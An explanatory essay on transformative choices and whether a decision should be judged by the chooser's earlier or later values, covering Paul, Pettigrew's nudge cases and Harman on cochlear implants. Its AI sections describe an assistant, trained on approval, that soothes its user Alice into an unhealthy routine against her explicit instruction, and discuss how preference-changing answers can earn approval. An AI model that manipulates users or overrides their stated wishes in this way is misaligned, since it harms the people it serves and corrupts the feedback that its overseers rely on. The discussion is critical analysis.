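# Transformative choices and AI: should a decision be judged before or after it changes the person judging it?

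## Choices that change the person who judges them

A transformative choice is a decision that changes the values of the person who makes it. Having a first child is the usual example; others are emigration, military service and religious conversion. Philosophers took up such choices because they are hard to fit into the standard theory of rational decision, which assumes that people know roughly what they want before they choose. Such choices also raise the question of how to judge them, since a person may use different standards afterwards than before. Designers of AI systems face the same question because people ask these systems for advice on how to live, and developers train the systems partly on whether people approve of the answers.

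*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a user named Alice, who has health troubles. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. But the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training, soothing her worries produced more satisfaction than steadily encouraging good habits. So the assistant soothes her, ignores her original wishes and supports her unhealthy eating routine, and Alice ends up content. By stipulation, her contentment is real, but the Alice who gave the instruction would have found this outcome horrifying and might well have called it manipulation.

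Should the assistant be judged by Alice as she was before the decision, or as she is after it? Before it, she gave the assistant an explicit instruction because she expected to weaken. But she has to live with the decision afterwards, and people are entitled to change their minds, so an assistant that held her forever to one anxious resolution would also be hard to defend. Alice's *earlier judgment* is her verdict on a decision before she takes it, by the values she holds then, and her *later judgment* is her verdict afterwards, by the values the decision has left her with. A *self-ratifying recommendation* is one that, once followed, gives the person values by which it looks right, whether or not it was.

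The trouble with self-ratifying recommendations is partly one of evidence. Alice's approval supports the assistant's conduct only if she would have been less likely to approve had the conduct been bad for her. In terms of probability, the weight of her approval is a ratio:

P(she approves, given that the conduct was good) ÷ P(she approves, given that it was bad)

Soothing can remove a worry whether or not the worry is well founded. If it works equally well in both cases, the ratio is 1, and her approval should move nobody. (It does not follow that the conduct was bad. Her approval is simply uninformative.)

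An *adaptive preference* is one that a person forms or weakens because their options are limited, as when someone stops wanting what they cannot have. Such preferences raise the same doubt about later approval, but philosophers disagree about when to give them less weight.

### Vampires and parents

The philosopher L. A. Paul introduced the vocabulary for this subject in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019) retells the book's opening story. Dracula offers you one chance to become a vampire forever. The vampires you consult are enthusiastic. A friend who has already turned admits that he hesitated because drinking blood seemed disgusting, but he says you have to become a vampire to understand the value of being one, and he is sure you will be happy. In the version Paul tells in *The Transformative Experience*, a piece for the website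 Edge, all your friends and family have already become vampires and recommend it.

Paul raises two doubts about this testimony. Vampires have a reputation for manipulation, and the bite itself may distort people's desires. The second doubt is more serious because it applies even if the vampires are honest. A sincere vampire whose desires had been changed by the bite would say exactly what the friend says, so the recommendation to become a vampire is self-ratifying.

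Paul calls an experience transformative if it is both *epistemically* and *personally* transformative. An epistemically transformative experience teaches a person something they could not have known without it. Paul's model is Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour. When Mary first sees red, she still learns what seeing red is like. A personally transformative experience changes a person's core preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is only epistemically transformative. Paul thinks the two kinds of change are often linked, since finding out what something is like can change a person's priorities.

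Paul's main real-life example is parenthood. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), she argues that a childless person is in the same position as Mary before she left the black-and-white room. Babysitting teaches someone how to hold a bottle, but not what it is like to create and raise their own child, with the hormonal changes and attachment that involves. For most people, though not all, becoming a parent also changes what they care about.

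### Two obstacles to the calculation

Standard decision theory tells a person to list the possible outcomes *o* of each action *a*, give each outcome a value V and a probability P, and add up:

EV(*a*) = Σ P(*o*, given *a*) × V(*o*)

The rational choice is the action with the highest total. Real people only approximate this, and Paul allows for approximation.

The first obstacle, Paul argues, is that a prospective parent cannot fix V, the value of the outcome, with any accuracy at all. People ordinarily decide whether to have a child by asking what it would be like, so the value rests largely on something they cannot know beforehand. Special rules for deciding under ignorance do not solve this. The maximin rule, for instance, doesn't use probabilities, but it still needs values to pick the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The person also cannot leave out what parenthood is like and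 add up the rest, such as career, money or the wish to pass on her genes, because the experience might be good or bad enough to outweigh all of them. She may guess a number and turn out to be right, but in Paul's view that is luck.

Even if someone could supply the numbers, a second obstacle would remain, because a change in core preferences changes V itself. The figures below are invented for illustration.

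| Who is judging | Value of childless life | Value of parenthood |
|---|---|---|
| The person before choosing | 7 | 4 |
| The same person after having a child | 3 | 9 |
| The same person after staying childless | 7 | 4 |

By her earlier judgment, she should stay childless. But whether she has the child or stays childless, she will later judge that she chose well. The formula takes only one value function and doesn't specify which to use. Paul remarks in a footnote that having a child may change a person's valuation of parenthood from negative to positive, and that there is sociological evidence of this happening.

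Preferences also change without any such upheaval. OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, gives the example of a one-year pass to Disney World that becomes valid only when the buyer turns 80. Someone who loves Disney World now would pay a lot for the pass, but can reasonably expect to care little for the park by then. Buying the pass doesn't affect what the buyer will like at 80, whereas in the parenthood case the choice itself determines which later self will judge it.

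Edna Ullmann-Margalit described this second obstacle decades before Paul's book. Her 1980s essay *Opting* compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works well for middle-sized objects and breaks down at the extremes. Her "big decisions" transform a person's beliefs and desires and cannot be undone, and the person knows this while choosing. The rejected option keeps what she calls a shadow presence, as a yardstick against which the person goes on measuring the life they lived. Since a choice is rational relative to someone's beliefs and desires, a big decision exchanges one "rationality base" for another, and the chooser has only the old one to reason from. In a note to a later version of the essay, *Big Decisions* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who put off having children because he did not want to become boring, like his friends who had. He had a child, became boring,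 and was happy. She responds to the question of whether he chose right by asking "Who is asking?" and "Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

### Small steps and discovery

Ullmann-Margalit concludes that the usual notion of rational choice does not apply to big decisions. She leaves open whether people can at least make them reasonably, but she suggests breaking a big decision into smaller, reversible steps. A couple can live together before marrying, and an academic with an offer abroad can first teach there for a term. This is sensible advice where it is possible, but a trial period may itself change the preferences of the person who has to decide whether to go back. In the unplanned version, which she calls *drifting*, people make one minor decision after another and see only in retrospect that the series determined the course of their lives. Alice drifted in this way, because she made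 a series of decisions about lunch and never faced a choice between her health and her peace of mind.

Paul's own answer is that a person cannot rationally choose parenthood for what it will be like, but she can rationally choose it because she wants to discover what it is like and who she will become. Paul calls this choosing for revelation. Someone who doesn't want to make that discovery can just as rationally decline.

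Few philosophers have accepted this. Villiger's survey of the debate, *Transformative Experience* (2024), collects three objections. First, if the unknown quality of an experience can outweigh every other value, it can also outweigh the value of discovery. Second, it is unclear what kind of value discovery has. If its value lies in how discovery feels, the chooser cannot know that beforehand either. If its value lies elsewhere, it is another of the considerations that Paul thought too weak to decide the matter. Third, wanting discovery does not help someone choose between two transformative options, since both offer it. Marcus Arvan's entry in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) reports a further worry, that the chooser cannot tell whether she will become someone who wishes she had never sought discovery.

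Revelation has another weakness as a standard for advice, because every transformation reveals something, including the ones that ruin people. So an adviser who recommended becoming a vampire for the sake of discovery could never be wrong.

### Knowing the value without knowing the experience

Most of Paul's critics challenge the first obstacle. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, distinguish knowing what an experience is like from knowing how good it is. Someone who has never spent a year in solitary confinement doesn't know what it is like but does know that it is bad. Their best example is the Mystery Closet, a free funfair attraction offering an experience that almost no customer has had before. Thousands have gone in, and all of them greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but she would clearly be rational to enter. When people's reactions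 differ, she can assign a probability to each. If half the people who eat durian quite like it and the other half feel slightly sick, she can give each result a probability of 0.5 and decide according to her attitude to risk.

Testimony is one of several sources of evidence about how good an unfamiliar experience would be. People can also judge from behavior, as when they see that a dog racing about on a beach is enjoying itself without knowing what it is like to be a dog. They can also draw on similar experiences. A kindergarten teacher who loves caring for children and does not much mind the mess, for example, has some grounds for estimating how parenthood would suit him.

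Paul had considered the statistical version of this reply. Many of the surveys she cites find lower average life satisfaction among parents with children at home, though the results are mixed. The idea of deciding by such data at all bothers her more. She imagines Anne, who has always expected a child to make her miserable but has one anyway because, according to the data, it will maximise her utility. Paul finds this bizarre. Dougherty and colleagues think Anne has merely learned something about her own prospects. They argue that an authentic choice has to aim at satisfying one's own preferences, whether one learns about them by imagination or by asking other people.

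Other critics think imagination can do more than Paul allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* summarises Amy Kind's view that a good imagination can scale up gradually from babysitting to parenthood, and Nomy Arpaly's that the problem is our "crappy" imaginations and our overconfidence in them, not any special kind of knowledge. Both views look weakest when someone gains or loses a whole sense, because there is little to scale up from. Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, argues that partial knowledge is enough for a rough value. Prospective parents can be sure that having a child is better than slow dismemberment without anaesthetic. That comparison sets a low bar, but it refutes the claim that they can assign no value at all. Some empirical support comes from a 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, cited by Villiger, which found that people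 predict their feelings no worse for transformative outcomes than for familiar ones.

These replies seriously weaken the first obstacle but barely address the second. If the Mystery Closet altered everyone who entered so that they came out delighted with closets, their reports would be just as unanimous, but Mary would have much less reason to go in. Chang acknowledges that even testimony from a person's exact double might reflect a change in outlook that the experience itself produced. She still counts such testimony as knowledge, and it is, but it is knowledge of how Mary would probably judge the choice later, which doesn't settle how far she should defer to that judgment. Accurate forecasts have the same limit. Alice could have correctly predicted that she would end up content and been appalled by the prediction. Dougherty and colleagues concede that changes in core preferences may make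 decision theory tricky to apply, but reply that this is an old problem that doesn't depend on the mystery of new experiences. They are probably right that the problem is old, but that doesn't resolve it.

### Training on approval

AI developers rely directly on people's verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method, people compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences and use its output as a reward function, a numerical rule that scores outcomes as a stand-in for what people want. They then adjust the first model so that its answers score highly. Carroll and colleagues object that techniques of this kind treat preferences as fixed when the system may be changing them. An answer earns the same score whether people approve of it because it was good or because it changed their preferences.

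Developers also have the more familiar worry that people cannot check much of what a capable system produces. A patient cannot verify a treatment plan that draws on hundreds of papers, and few managers can read the software they pay for. If people approve whatever looks good, training rewards output that looks good even when it isn't. One proposed remedy is to ask for approval only after the system has explained its reasons, perhaps with a second system assigned to find fault. The person's verdict at the end becomes the standard. This is attractive because a patient who could never have devised the treatment plan can often tell, once she understands it, whether it serves what she wants.

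The remedy works only if explanations add to what people know without changing what they want. Both conditions may fail in transformative choices. No explanation would have shown Mary what red is like, and explanations can change desires as well as beliefs. Alice's assistant changed her with reassurance alone. If it had presented that reassurance as an explanation of why fast food was nothing to worry about, she might well have given her approval before eating her first burger.

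## Nudging someone into parenthood

Governments also steer people's decisions, and the best-known test of whether they may do so relies on the later judgment. A *nudge* is a way of presenting a choice that makes one option more likely without removing the others or making them hard to choose. An employer nudges its staff by enrolling them in a pension scheme they are free to leave, and a cafeteria manager nudges customers by listing the healthy dishes first. Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, made the idea popular in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Under their test, a nudge should make people "better off, as judged by themselves".

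Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, explains that he and Thaler accept that nudging is paternalistic and meant the test to constrain that paternalism. He compares a good nudge to a satnav, which may find a better route than the driver would but leaves the choice of destination to the driver. Many nudges fit this description. A man with heart disease wants to take his pills but keeps forgetting, so his doctor texts him reminders. A smoker who has long wanted to quit finally does because he can't bear the pictures on the packet. Both men would have welcomed the nudge beforehand and are glad of it afterwards, so the test gives the same result whether it uses their earlier or later judgment.

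The timing matters when the nudge itself produces the preference. Sunstein imagines an employee who lands by default in a cheap health plan with thin coverage, likes it and doesn't switch. If the default were an expensive, generous plan, she would like that one and keep it too. Similarly, a patient who is unsure about an operation agrees to it if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, and declines if the doctor stresses what he could lose by going ahead. Whichever nudge these people receive, they will say that they are better off. Sunstein concedes that somebody then has to choose between the nudges by looking directly at people's welfare. He maintains that the test still rules out nudges whose results people dislike. But a self-ratifying recommendation reliably wins people over, so the test will never rule it out. Sunstein is uneasy about this and quotes the end of Orwell's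 *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother.

Becoming a parent can change a person's core values in a way that choosing a health plan usually doesn't. In *As Judged by Themselves*, which circulated in draft from 2019, Paul and Sunstein (2025) raise the same difficulty for transformative experiences. People may be happy whichever way they chose, so the test gives no unique answer. A government that wants more births might nudge its citizens towards having children, while one that wants fewer might nudge them away. Both could later point to many contented citizens, so both nudges would pass. Paul and Sunstein think that assessing welfare directly might settle such cases, but they acknowledge serious doubts about whether any common scale exists for such different lives.

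### A happy parent and an unhappy one

Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, states the test more exactly. A nudge is legitimate if the person, once nudged, would be glad of it given plenty of time to reflect, all the relevant evidence, unlimited powers of reasoning and no irrational habits of thought. The would-be nudger only has to work out what she would say, without asking her.

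In the case he calls Happy Parent, someone without children is deciding whether to adopt. She prefers to stay child-free because she values her friendships, her volunteering and the money she can give to causes she cares about. But she has talked to enough parents to know that if she adopted, she would probably bond with the child so strongly that her preference would reverse. The government nudges her into adopting, and her values change as she predicted. She is now glad of the nudge, so it passes the test.

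Pettigrew thinks this is the wrong verdict. Thaler and Sunstein mostly want to help people find better means to the ends they already have, but here the government has steered someone towards an end she did not have, knowing that she would acquire it on the way. More evidence or better powers of reasoning would not change her judgement, because she already knows the facts, reasons well and loves her child. *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on Cardiff University's philosophy blog Open for Debate, points out that a parent might approve even if the government had used subliminal messages or emotional blackmail, because she now values the outcome so much. This reasoning resembles the "I'll be glad I did it" argument, which the philosopher Elizabeth Harman has criticised.

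The obvious fix is the *both-times test*, which a decision passes only if the person endorses it both before and after it changes them. The woman in Happy Parent would have refused the nudge beforehand, so the nudge now fails, as it should.

To show that this repair is not enough, Pettigrew uses a second case, Unhappy Parent, which adapts an example by the philosopher Krister Bykvist. This time the person values both lives highly and slightly prefers parenthood. If she stays child-free, she will keep those values and always feel a little regret. If she adopts, she will come to value her life as a parent very little, but she will value the child-free alternative even less. He puts numbers on both cases:

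| Who is judging | Happy Parent: child-free life | Happy Parent: parenthood | Unhappy Parent: child-free life | Unhappy Parent: parenthood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person before choosing | 12 | 8 | 120 | 128 |
| The same person after adopting | 4 | 128 | 8 | 12 |
| The same person after staying child-free | 12 | 8 | 120 | 128 |

In Unhappy Parent, every row favours parenthood. The nudge passes the both-times test, and it would pass even if every possible later self had to agree. Yet it takes her from a life she would value at 120 to one she values at 12. Pettigrew thinks she would do better to stay child-free and put up with the regret, and most readers will probably agree. The case is plausible, since an exhausted parent may think life has gone badly since the adoption and still be unable to wish the child away.

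The both-times test fails here because it uses only the person's ranking of the two lives at each time, not how much she values either of them.

### Adding up the selves

Pettigrew's solution keeps the two moments of judgment but changes what the person consults at each. He calls the values she holds at a given time her *local utilities*. In his view she shouldn't decide by these alone, because she is deciding on behalf of all the selves she has been and will be. She should combine their local utilities into a *global utility* for each outcome:

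G(outcome) = Σ (weight of each self) × (value that self places on the outcome)

The sum covers only the selves who would exist in that outcome, and their weights add up to 1. A nudge is legitimate if the person's global utilities favour it both before and after.

For illustration, he supposes the person gives her present self three quarters of the weight and her future self one quarter. In Happy Parent, the global utility of parenthood before the adoption is then ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38. Staying child-free scores 12 under any weights, because her values never change in that future, so she should favour adopting. In Unhappy Parent, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 and the child-free life scores 120, so she should decline.

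The calculation has to come out the same way after the nudge. Suppose that as a parent she again gives three quarters of the weight to her self at that time. In Happy Parent, parenthood then scores 98 against 12, so the nudge passes both before and after. In Unhappy Parent, it scores 41 against 120, so the nudge fails both times.

This is awkward for Pettigrew, since he introduced Happy Parent as a nudge that seemed plainly illegitimate and it now passes his own test. He could reply that adoption seemed wrong only because it did not serve the woman's ends, and that it does serve them if she really gives her future self a quarter of the weight. That may satisfy someone who objected to the nudge because it thwarted her, but not someone who objected because the government was changing her mind.

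To see how far these verdicts depend on the weights, let *w* be the weight on the future self. Before the adoption in Happy Parent, parenthood scores 8(1 − *w*) + 128*w*, or 8 + 120*w*. This exceeds 12 when *w* is greater than 1/30, so a person who gives the parent she would become even 4 per cent of the weight should want to adopt. In Unhappy Parent, parenthood scores 128 − 116*w*, which exceeds 120 only when *w* is less than 2/29. For adoption to win, her present self would need more than 27/29 of the weight, or about 93 per cent.

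Between those two thresholds, judging a nudge again after the choice can change the result. Someone who gives her future self 5 per cent of the weight would approve both nudges beforehand, by 14 to 12 and by 122.2 to 120. But once she had become the unhappy parent and gave most of the weight to her self at that point, parenthood would score far below 120 and the second nudge would fail.

The thresholds are low because the numbers are extreme. If the happy parent valued parenthood at 20 instead of 128, weights of ¾ and ¼ would give it a score of 11, and the nudge would fail. Even then, she would still tell her friends that she was glad she had adopted.

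Her gladness never enters the calculation. None of these sums uses the happy parent's score of 4 for the life she gave up or the unhappy parent's score of 8. Pettigrew (2018) defends this in *Choosing for Changing Selves* with an example about dessert. One pill makes a diner love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more. Another makes the diner hate lemon sorbet and hate the ice cream slightly less. The cafeteria offers the first pill followed by sorbet, or the second followed by ice cream. Either way the diner will prefer ice cream to sorbet, and only the second option serves ice cream. The first option is still obviously better, because it ends with a dessert the diner loves.

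If that is right, an intervener gains nothing by making people prefer the path they took to the one they gave up, but can still gain a great deal by making them value their path very highly.

### Very strong preferences

Suppose an intervener can choose *k*, how intensely the future self will value the new life, and the other numbers stay as they were in Happy Parent. Judged before the nudge, parenthood wins if 8(1 − *w*) + *kw* is greater than 12, where *w* is the weight on the future self. So *k* must exceed 8 + 4/*w*, which is 24 when *w* is ¼ and 408 when *w* is 1 per cent. For any fixed weight above zero, a high enough *k* makes parenthood win. Asking the person again afterwards doesn't help, because the self with the intense preference will then set the weights.

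Pettigrew discusses a version of this problem in which people change their own values. He calls it the Stoic objection, after the advice to adjust one's desires to the world. Suppose someone's past, present and future selves all have equal weight. As an activist, she could make her society less oppressive, and all three selves would value the result at 6. Or she could leave the society as it is, which her past and present selves value at 2, and train herself to like it. If her future self came to value the unchanged society at more than 14, the total would favour learning to like oppression she could have reduced, a conclusion Pettigrew finds monstrous.

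Part of Pettigrew's answer is that selves with morally abhorrent values need get no weight. That excludes the lover of oppression, but enjoying parenthood isn't abhorrent. For cases like parenthood, he suggests giving less weight to selves whose values are further from one's present ones. His example is Fernando, who can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that by retirement he will no longer want to. If the older Fernando's values had a fixed weight, a strong enough wish to keep the money would mean he shouldn't sign. If the weight shrinks as those values become more extreme, Pettigrew argues, the lower weight offsets the stronger wish, and Fernando should still sign.

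They balance only if the weight shrinks fast enough. To resist a future self who values parenthood at 128, the woman in Happy Parent must give that self no more than 1/30 of the weight. If the value were 1,208, the limit would be 1/300. A weight that fell more slowly would eventually be outweighed by a sufficiently intense preference, and Pettigrew doesn't specify a rate. In the 2023 paper, he allows people to discount unfamiliar selves in this way but doesn't require it, and they may also divide the weight equally. He even thinks people might owe significant weight to future selves whom a decision will greatly affect. Any fixed minimum, however small, would again let an intervener justify the nudge by making the future preference intense enough.

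If she does discount steeply enough, however, the happy parent's 128 gets a weight of 1/30 or less, and the nudge that Pettigrew approved by 38 to 12 no longer passes. The formula cannot distinguish a woman who came to love her child from one who was drugged into the same devotion, because it uses the same numbers for both and does not include how the change came about.

Discounting unfamiliar values also protects a person's current values, whatever they are. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, illustrates this with Fernanda, Fernando's mirror image. She wants to spend the tenth of her pension on quirky portraits but knows that by retirement she would rather give it to charity. If she gives more weight to values closer to her present ones, she should commit herself to the portraits. Burri thinks it is at least as reasonable for her to give more weight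 to the older Fernanda, whose values are morally better. The same discount that stops an intervener from corrupting Fernando would stop Fernanda from committing herself to her own improvement. This is a form of *lock-in*, which means holding a person to the values they had at one moment and blocking changes they might have good reason to make.

### Weights that nobody knows

To apply the test, an outsider has to find out what weights the person uses, which Pettigrew thinks is difficult but possible. What people say and choose gives some evidence of their weights, and so does other people's behaviour. If someone says that she doesn't recognise herself in the parent she would become, she probably gives that parent little weight. Pettigrew adds that ordinary nudges already require this sort of knowledge. Whether a government may nudge someone to raise her monthly pension contribution from £140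 to £200 depends partly on how much she cares about her retired self, and on whether her level of concern is irrational or just different from the government's. He thinks the government should nearly always defer to her own view of what is rational.

Many people have never considered how much their future selves should count. The problem is harder if the woman in Happy Parent is one of them. Suppose she would favour staying child-free if she did consider it. May the government nudge her into adopting before she does?

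On an influential account, which Pettigrew takes from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, people are autonomous if on reflection they endorse their ends and the way they acquired them. The happy parent does, so Pettigrew accepts that on this account the nudge does not violate her autonomy. But the nudge helped to produce her endorsement, which is the original difficulty again. Pettigrew argues instead that the nudge is wrong because a government that shapes its citizens' ends is abusing its power, just as it would be if it put party propaganda into schools. He allows that the same might hold for any other actor with very significant power over someone's life.

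Pettigrew would permit the nudge only if there were strong evidence that the woman, had she considered the matter, would have weighted her different selves in a way that favoured the nudge both before and after it. That evidence would almost certainly be statistical, showing that nearly everyone like her who has thought about it weights their selves that way. Pettigrew isn't troubled that some people may feel this treats them as types, because predicting that someone will prefer an hour of pleasure to an hour of pain doesn't deny their freedom to choose the pain.

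A bigger worry is whom the statistics include. Parenthood may have shaped the weights of parents who settled them after having children, so a survey of mostly such parents would repeat the mistake of asking only afterwards. The evidence would have to come from people who settled their weights while still childless, and researchers would need to ask them at the time, since parents may misremember their earlier views.

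Burri objects that the theory gives little help even to a person deciding for herself. Rationality requires only that the weights add up to 1, and almost any decision will come out as correct under some set of them. Burri accepts that perhaps no decision theory can do much better. But this freedom also tempts an intervener who has already decided to nudge to look for weights that permit it. Pettigrew's requirement that the weights be those of the person being nudged is meant to prevent this, but he concludes that the knowledge this takes is hard to get.

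### One scale for different selves

The arithmetic also requires the parent's 128 and the childless woman's 12 to be on the same scale, but nothing in either woman's preferences guarantees this. If we divide both of the happy parent's numbers by ten, she values the child-free life at 0.4 and parenthood at 12.8. She still prefers parenthood, and her choices between gambles stay the same. But parenthood now scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 12.8 = 9.2, which is less than 12, so the nudge fails.

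Economists face this problem when they compare the welfare of different people. One of their proposals is to set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1. Pettigrew rejects it with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining worse ways for life to go. Each new worst outcome becomes the 0 and raises the values of the outcomes in between, so Michael's lemon ice cream counts as worth more to him each time. In another proposal, from the economist John Harsanyi, a person uses empathy to imagine being each individual in each situation, then ranks the results. That might work for a person's self next week, but if Paul is right about the limits of imagination, it is least reliable for a transformative experience.

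His own proposal relies on comparing differences. A parent might judge that she values family life more than she did before the adoption, and that the increase is as large as the difference in value she used to see between a good job and a dull one. Two such judgments are enough to put her old and new values on a single scale, without measuring the absolute strength of any desire.

This is a modest demand, and people do talk this way. The parent is best placed to make these comparisons, but she makes them after the change, from memory of what she used to care about. Before the adoption, the childless woman and the government can only predict what she would say as a parent. An intervention strong enough to change her values might also change how strongly she remembers holding the old ones, and any such error would make the sum wrong.

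Someone could respond by rejecting all comparisons between selves. That would rule out Pettigrew's repair, but it would also make Unhappy Parent much less compelling, because the case against that nudge is that 12 is so much less than 120. Without a common scale, only the rankings remain, and they all favour adoption.

### One person or several

Paul has complained that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as if they were other people, and Pettigrew does so openly. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he describes himself as a corporate entity made up of different selves, with the present one making decisions for the rest until the next takes over. He thinks the present self has something like a moral duty to consider the others, including past selves who made sacrifices for it. He notes precedents for this view in David Hume and, on some interpretations, in the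 Buddhist doctrine that there is no unchanging self.

The comparison with other people explains why a childless woman should care about the values of a parent she doesn't yet resemble. Pettigrew also uses it to address whether she should average her weights as well as her values, since both may change over time. He replies that someone choosing for a group has to consider what its members want, but doesn't have to adopt the weights that each of them would use if they were choosing.

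The comparison fails where it matters most for transformative choices, because the head of an ordinary group makes decisions for members who already exist. In Happy Parent, the decision determines whether the member who values parenthood at 128 will ever exist. Most people don't think they have to create a stranger just because the stranger would be delighted to exist. If the future parent is like another person, her delight seems a weak reason for creating her, and the 128 should perhaps not count at all until she exists. If she is the same woman a few years later, the 128 is part of how well her own life will go. But then it is hard to see why finding the parent's values strange would justify her in shrinking it to a quarter or a thirtieth.

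## Deciding for a deaf infant

Parents sometimes have to make a transformative choice for a baby, who has no settled values and so no earlier judgment to consult. The first half of the both-times test can't be applied, and Pettigrew's weighted sum would include only later selves. So parents tend to ask whether they and the child will later be glad of the decision.

Philosophers have discussed this most in connection with cochlear implants, which surgeons place in the inner ear to stimulate the auditory nerve. Many profoundly deaf people can make out speech with an implant, though it does not give them ordinary hearing. Howard (2015) notes in *Transforming Others* that implants generally help a child's speech most if the child gets them before the age of three, so the parents usually decide. Nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, who may struggle to imagine how a deaf adult would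 see the choice.

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, imagines the parents of a deaf baby called Stevie. They would rather not put him through surgery, so they first consider life without the implant. They have deaf friends who value the lives they have led and don't wish anyone had cured them as babies. ("Cure" is Harman's word, and many Deaf people reject it.) Stevie's parents predict that he too will become a happy deaf adult, with a character and friendships that deafness has helped to shape. They expect to love him as that person and not to wish for an utterly different son. Since they will be glad they refused the implant, they conclude that they should refuse it.

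If Stevie's parents choose the implant instead, he will grow up using speech, which will shape his character and friendships just as deafness would have. They will love that son and would not exchange him for the deaf man he might have been. They will be glad they chose the implant, so by the same reasoning they should choose it. But they cannot be obliged both to choose it and to refuse it, so the reasoning must fail in at least one of the two cases.

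Harman rejects the weaker conclusion that both options are reasonable and the parents can't go wrong. Her example is a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. If the girl has one now, she will love the child and be glad she had it, and the same will be true of a different child if she waits until her twenties. It doesn't follow that both plans are reasonable, because her life will go much better if she waits, and an ordinary fourteen-year-old can see that.

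### Reflection for Desires

People nevertheless reason this way all the time, often successfully. One evening Harman was deciding whether to work on a philosophy paper or go to a film. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should work, which seems sensible.

She suggests that such reasoning relies on a principle she calls *Reflection for Desires*. Under this principle, people should now prefer something to be the case if they reasonably believe that they will later prefer it, that this later preference will be reasonable, and that they will then be no worse placed to know the facts or judge what is valuable.

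The principle looks plausible because a similar one seems to hold for beliefs. If a woman knows that tomorrow's test results will reasonably convince her that she is anaemic, it would be odd for her to doubt it today. Her later self is like an expert who has seen at least as much evidence as she has. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen stated such a principle in 1984, and others have since argued about its exact form.

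Harman points out that the principle covers only people who have already settled on an option, since the others can't yet predict what they will be glad of. So, strangely, it would require one couple to prefer refusing the implant for Stevie and another couple, with an identical baby, to prefer accepting it, and each would be right simply because they had already decided.

Harman's explanation is that beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same from one day to the next, while what a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom she loves, which can change. When Stevie is twenty, his parents love a particular deaf man and have good reason to be glad that he is who he is. While he is a baby, there is no such man for them to love. They can foresee the attachment, but they don't have it yet, so it can't justify preferring that future now.

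Harman denies that love has biased the parents and made their later preference unreasonable. The parents can accept that Stevie's life would have gone better with hearing and still not wish for a different son. Similarly, a woman who became a mother at fourteen can believe she should have waited and still be glad she didn't. This makes Stevie's case harder than Paul's story about vampires, whose enthusiasm might be a delusion. His parents' later judgment would be well informed and reasonable, but it still wouldn't show that they had chosen well.

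No new attachment affects Harman's choice between finishing her paper and seeing the film. Finishing the paper matters more to her both tonight and tomorrow, which is why she should work and why she will be glad if she does. Her future gladness is therefore, in her phrase, "genuinely indicative" of what she should do. She thinks "I'll be glad I did it" is usually a good reason to believe one should do something, but other facts can defeat it. One such fact is that the gladness would rest on misleading evidence. Another is that it would come from love for someone, as it would for Stevie's parents. A third is that it would come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been, as Stevie's own gladness might.

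Asking which choice would make someone *more* glad doesn't help either. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave her and her other children considerably worse off. She would be intensely glad if she had the child, because she would find the thought of the child's not existing unbearable, whereas she would feel only the milder gladness of having made a prudent decision if she didn't. Harman thinks she clearly should not have the child.

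### What Deaf critics object to

Harman believes that the same mistake explains much of the opposition to implants among Deaf people. Writers often use a capital D for people who identify with a signing community. In her reconstruction, deaf adults are glad that nobody cured them, which is reasonable. From this they infer that everyone should have wanted them to stay deaf when they were babies, and therefore that nobody should cure deaf babies now. Harman replies that people can value deaf adults as they are while choosing hearing for a child whose character has not yet formed.

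She also claims that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, because deafness limits a person's possibilities and the distinctive experiences of Deaf life do not outweigh the loss. She can refute Reflection for Desires without this claim, by showing only that Stevie's parents are not *required* to prefer refusing the implant. She does not think that parents should remove every burden they can. For example, she thinks they should not change a child's race or sexual orientation to spare the child from prejudice. She tentatively suggests that this is because those burdens come almost entirely from prejudice, while most of the burdens of deafness do not.

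Howard sees too little reason to believe that Stevie's life would go better with an implant. Deafness may close off some possibilities or make them harder to reach, but it opens others, and Harman would have to say much more to convince Howard that the losses are greater. Howard thinks parents who refuse the implant may be making the right decision for a bad reason. She also thinks they should ask whether Stevie will be glad about the decision, not just whether they will.

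Harman's reconstruction fits some of what deaf adults have said, but Deaf organisations also make objections that do not depend on whether anyone is glad later. The Canadian Association of the Deaf does not object to adults choosing implants for themselves, but it is concerned about young children, who it says need access to sign language whether or not they have an implant. The World Federation of the Deaf's *Position Paper on Access to National Sign Languages as a Health Need* describes *language deprivation*, a persistent lack of access to any natural language during the years when children normally acquire one. The federation blames systems that favour implants and speech therapy and exclude sign languages. The National Association of the Deaf's *Implications of Language Deprivation* cites an estimate that perhaps as many as 70 per cent of all deaf children, not only those with implants,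 are deprived of language.

If these organisations are right, an implant could leave Stevie worse off even if he grew up to be grateful for it. This is a stronger argument against raising him without sign language than against the implant, since his parents could give him both. Howard reports that medical experts suggest speaking to implanted children at home and at school, which may discourage families from also using sign language.

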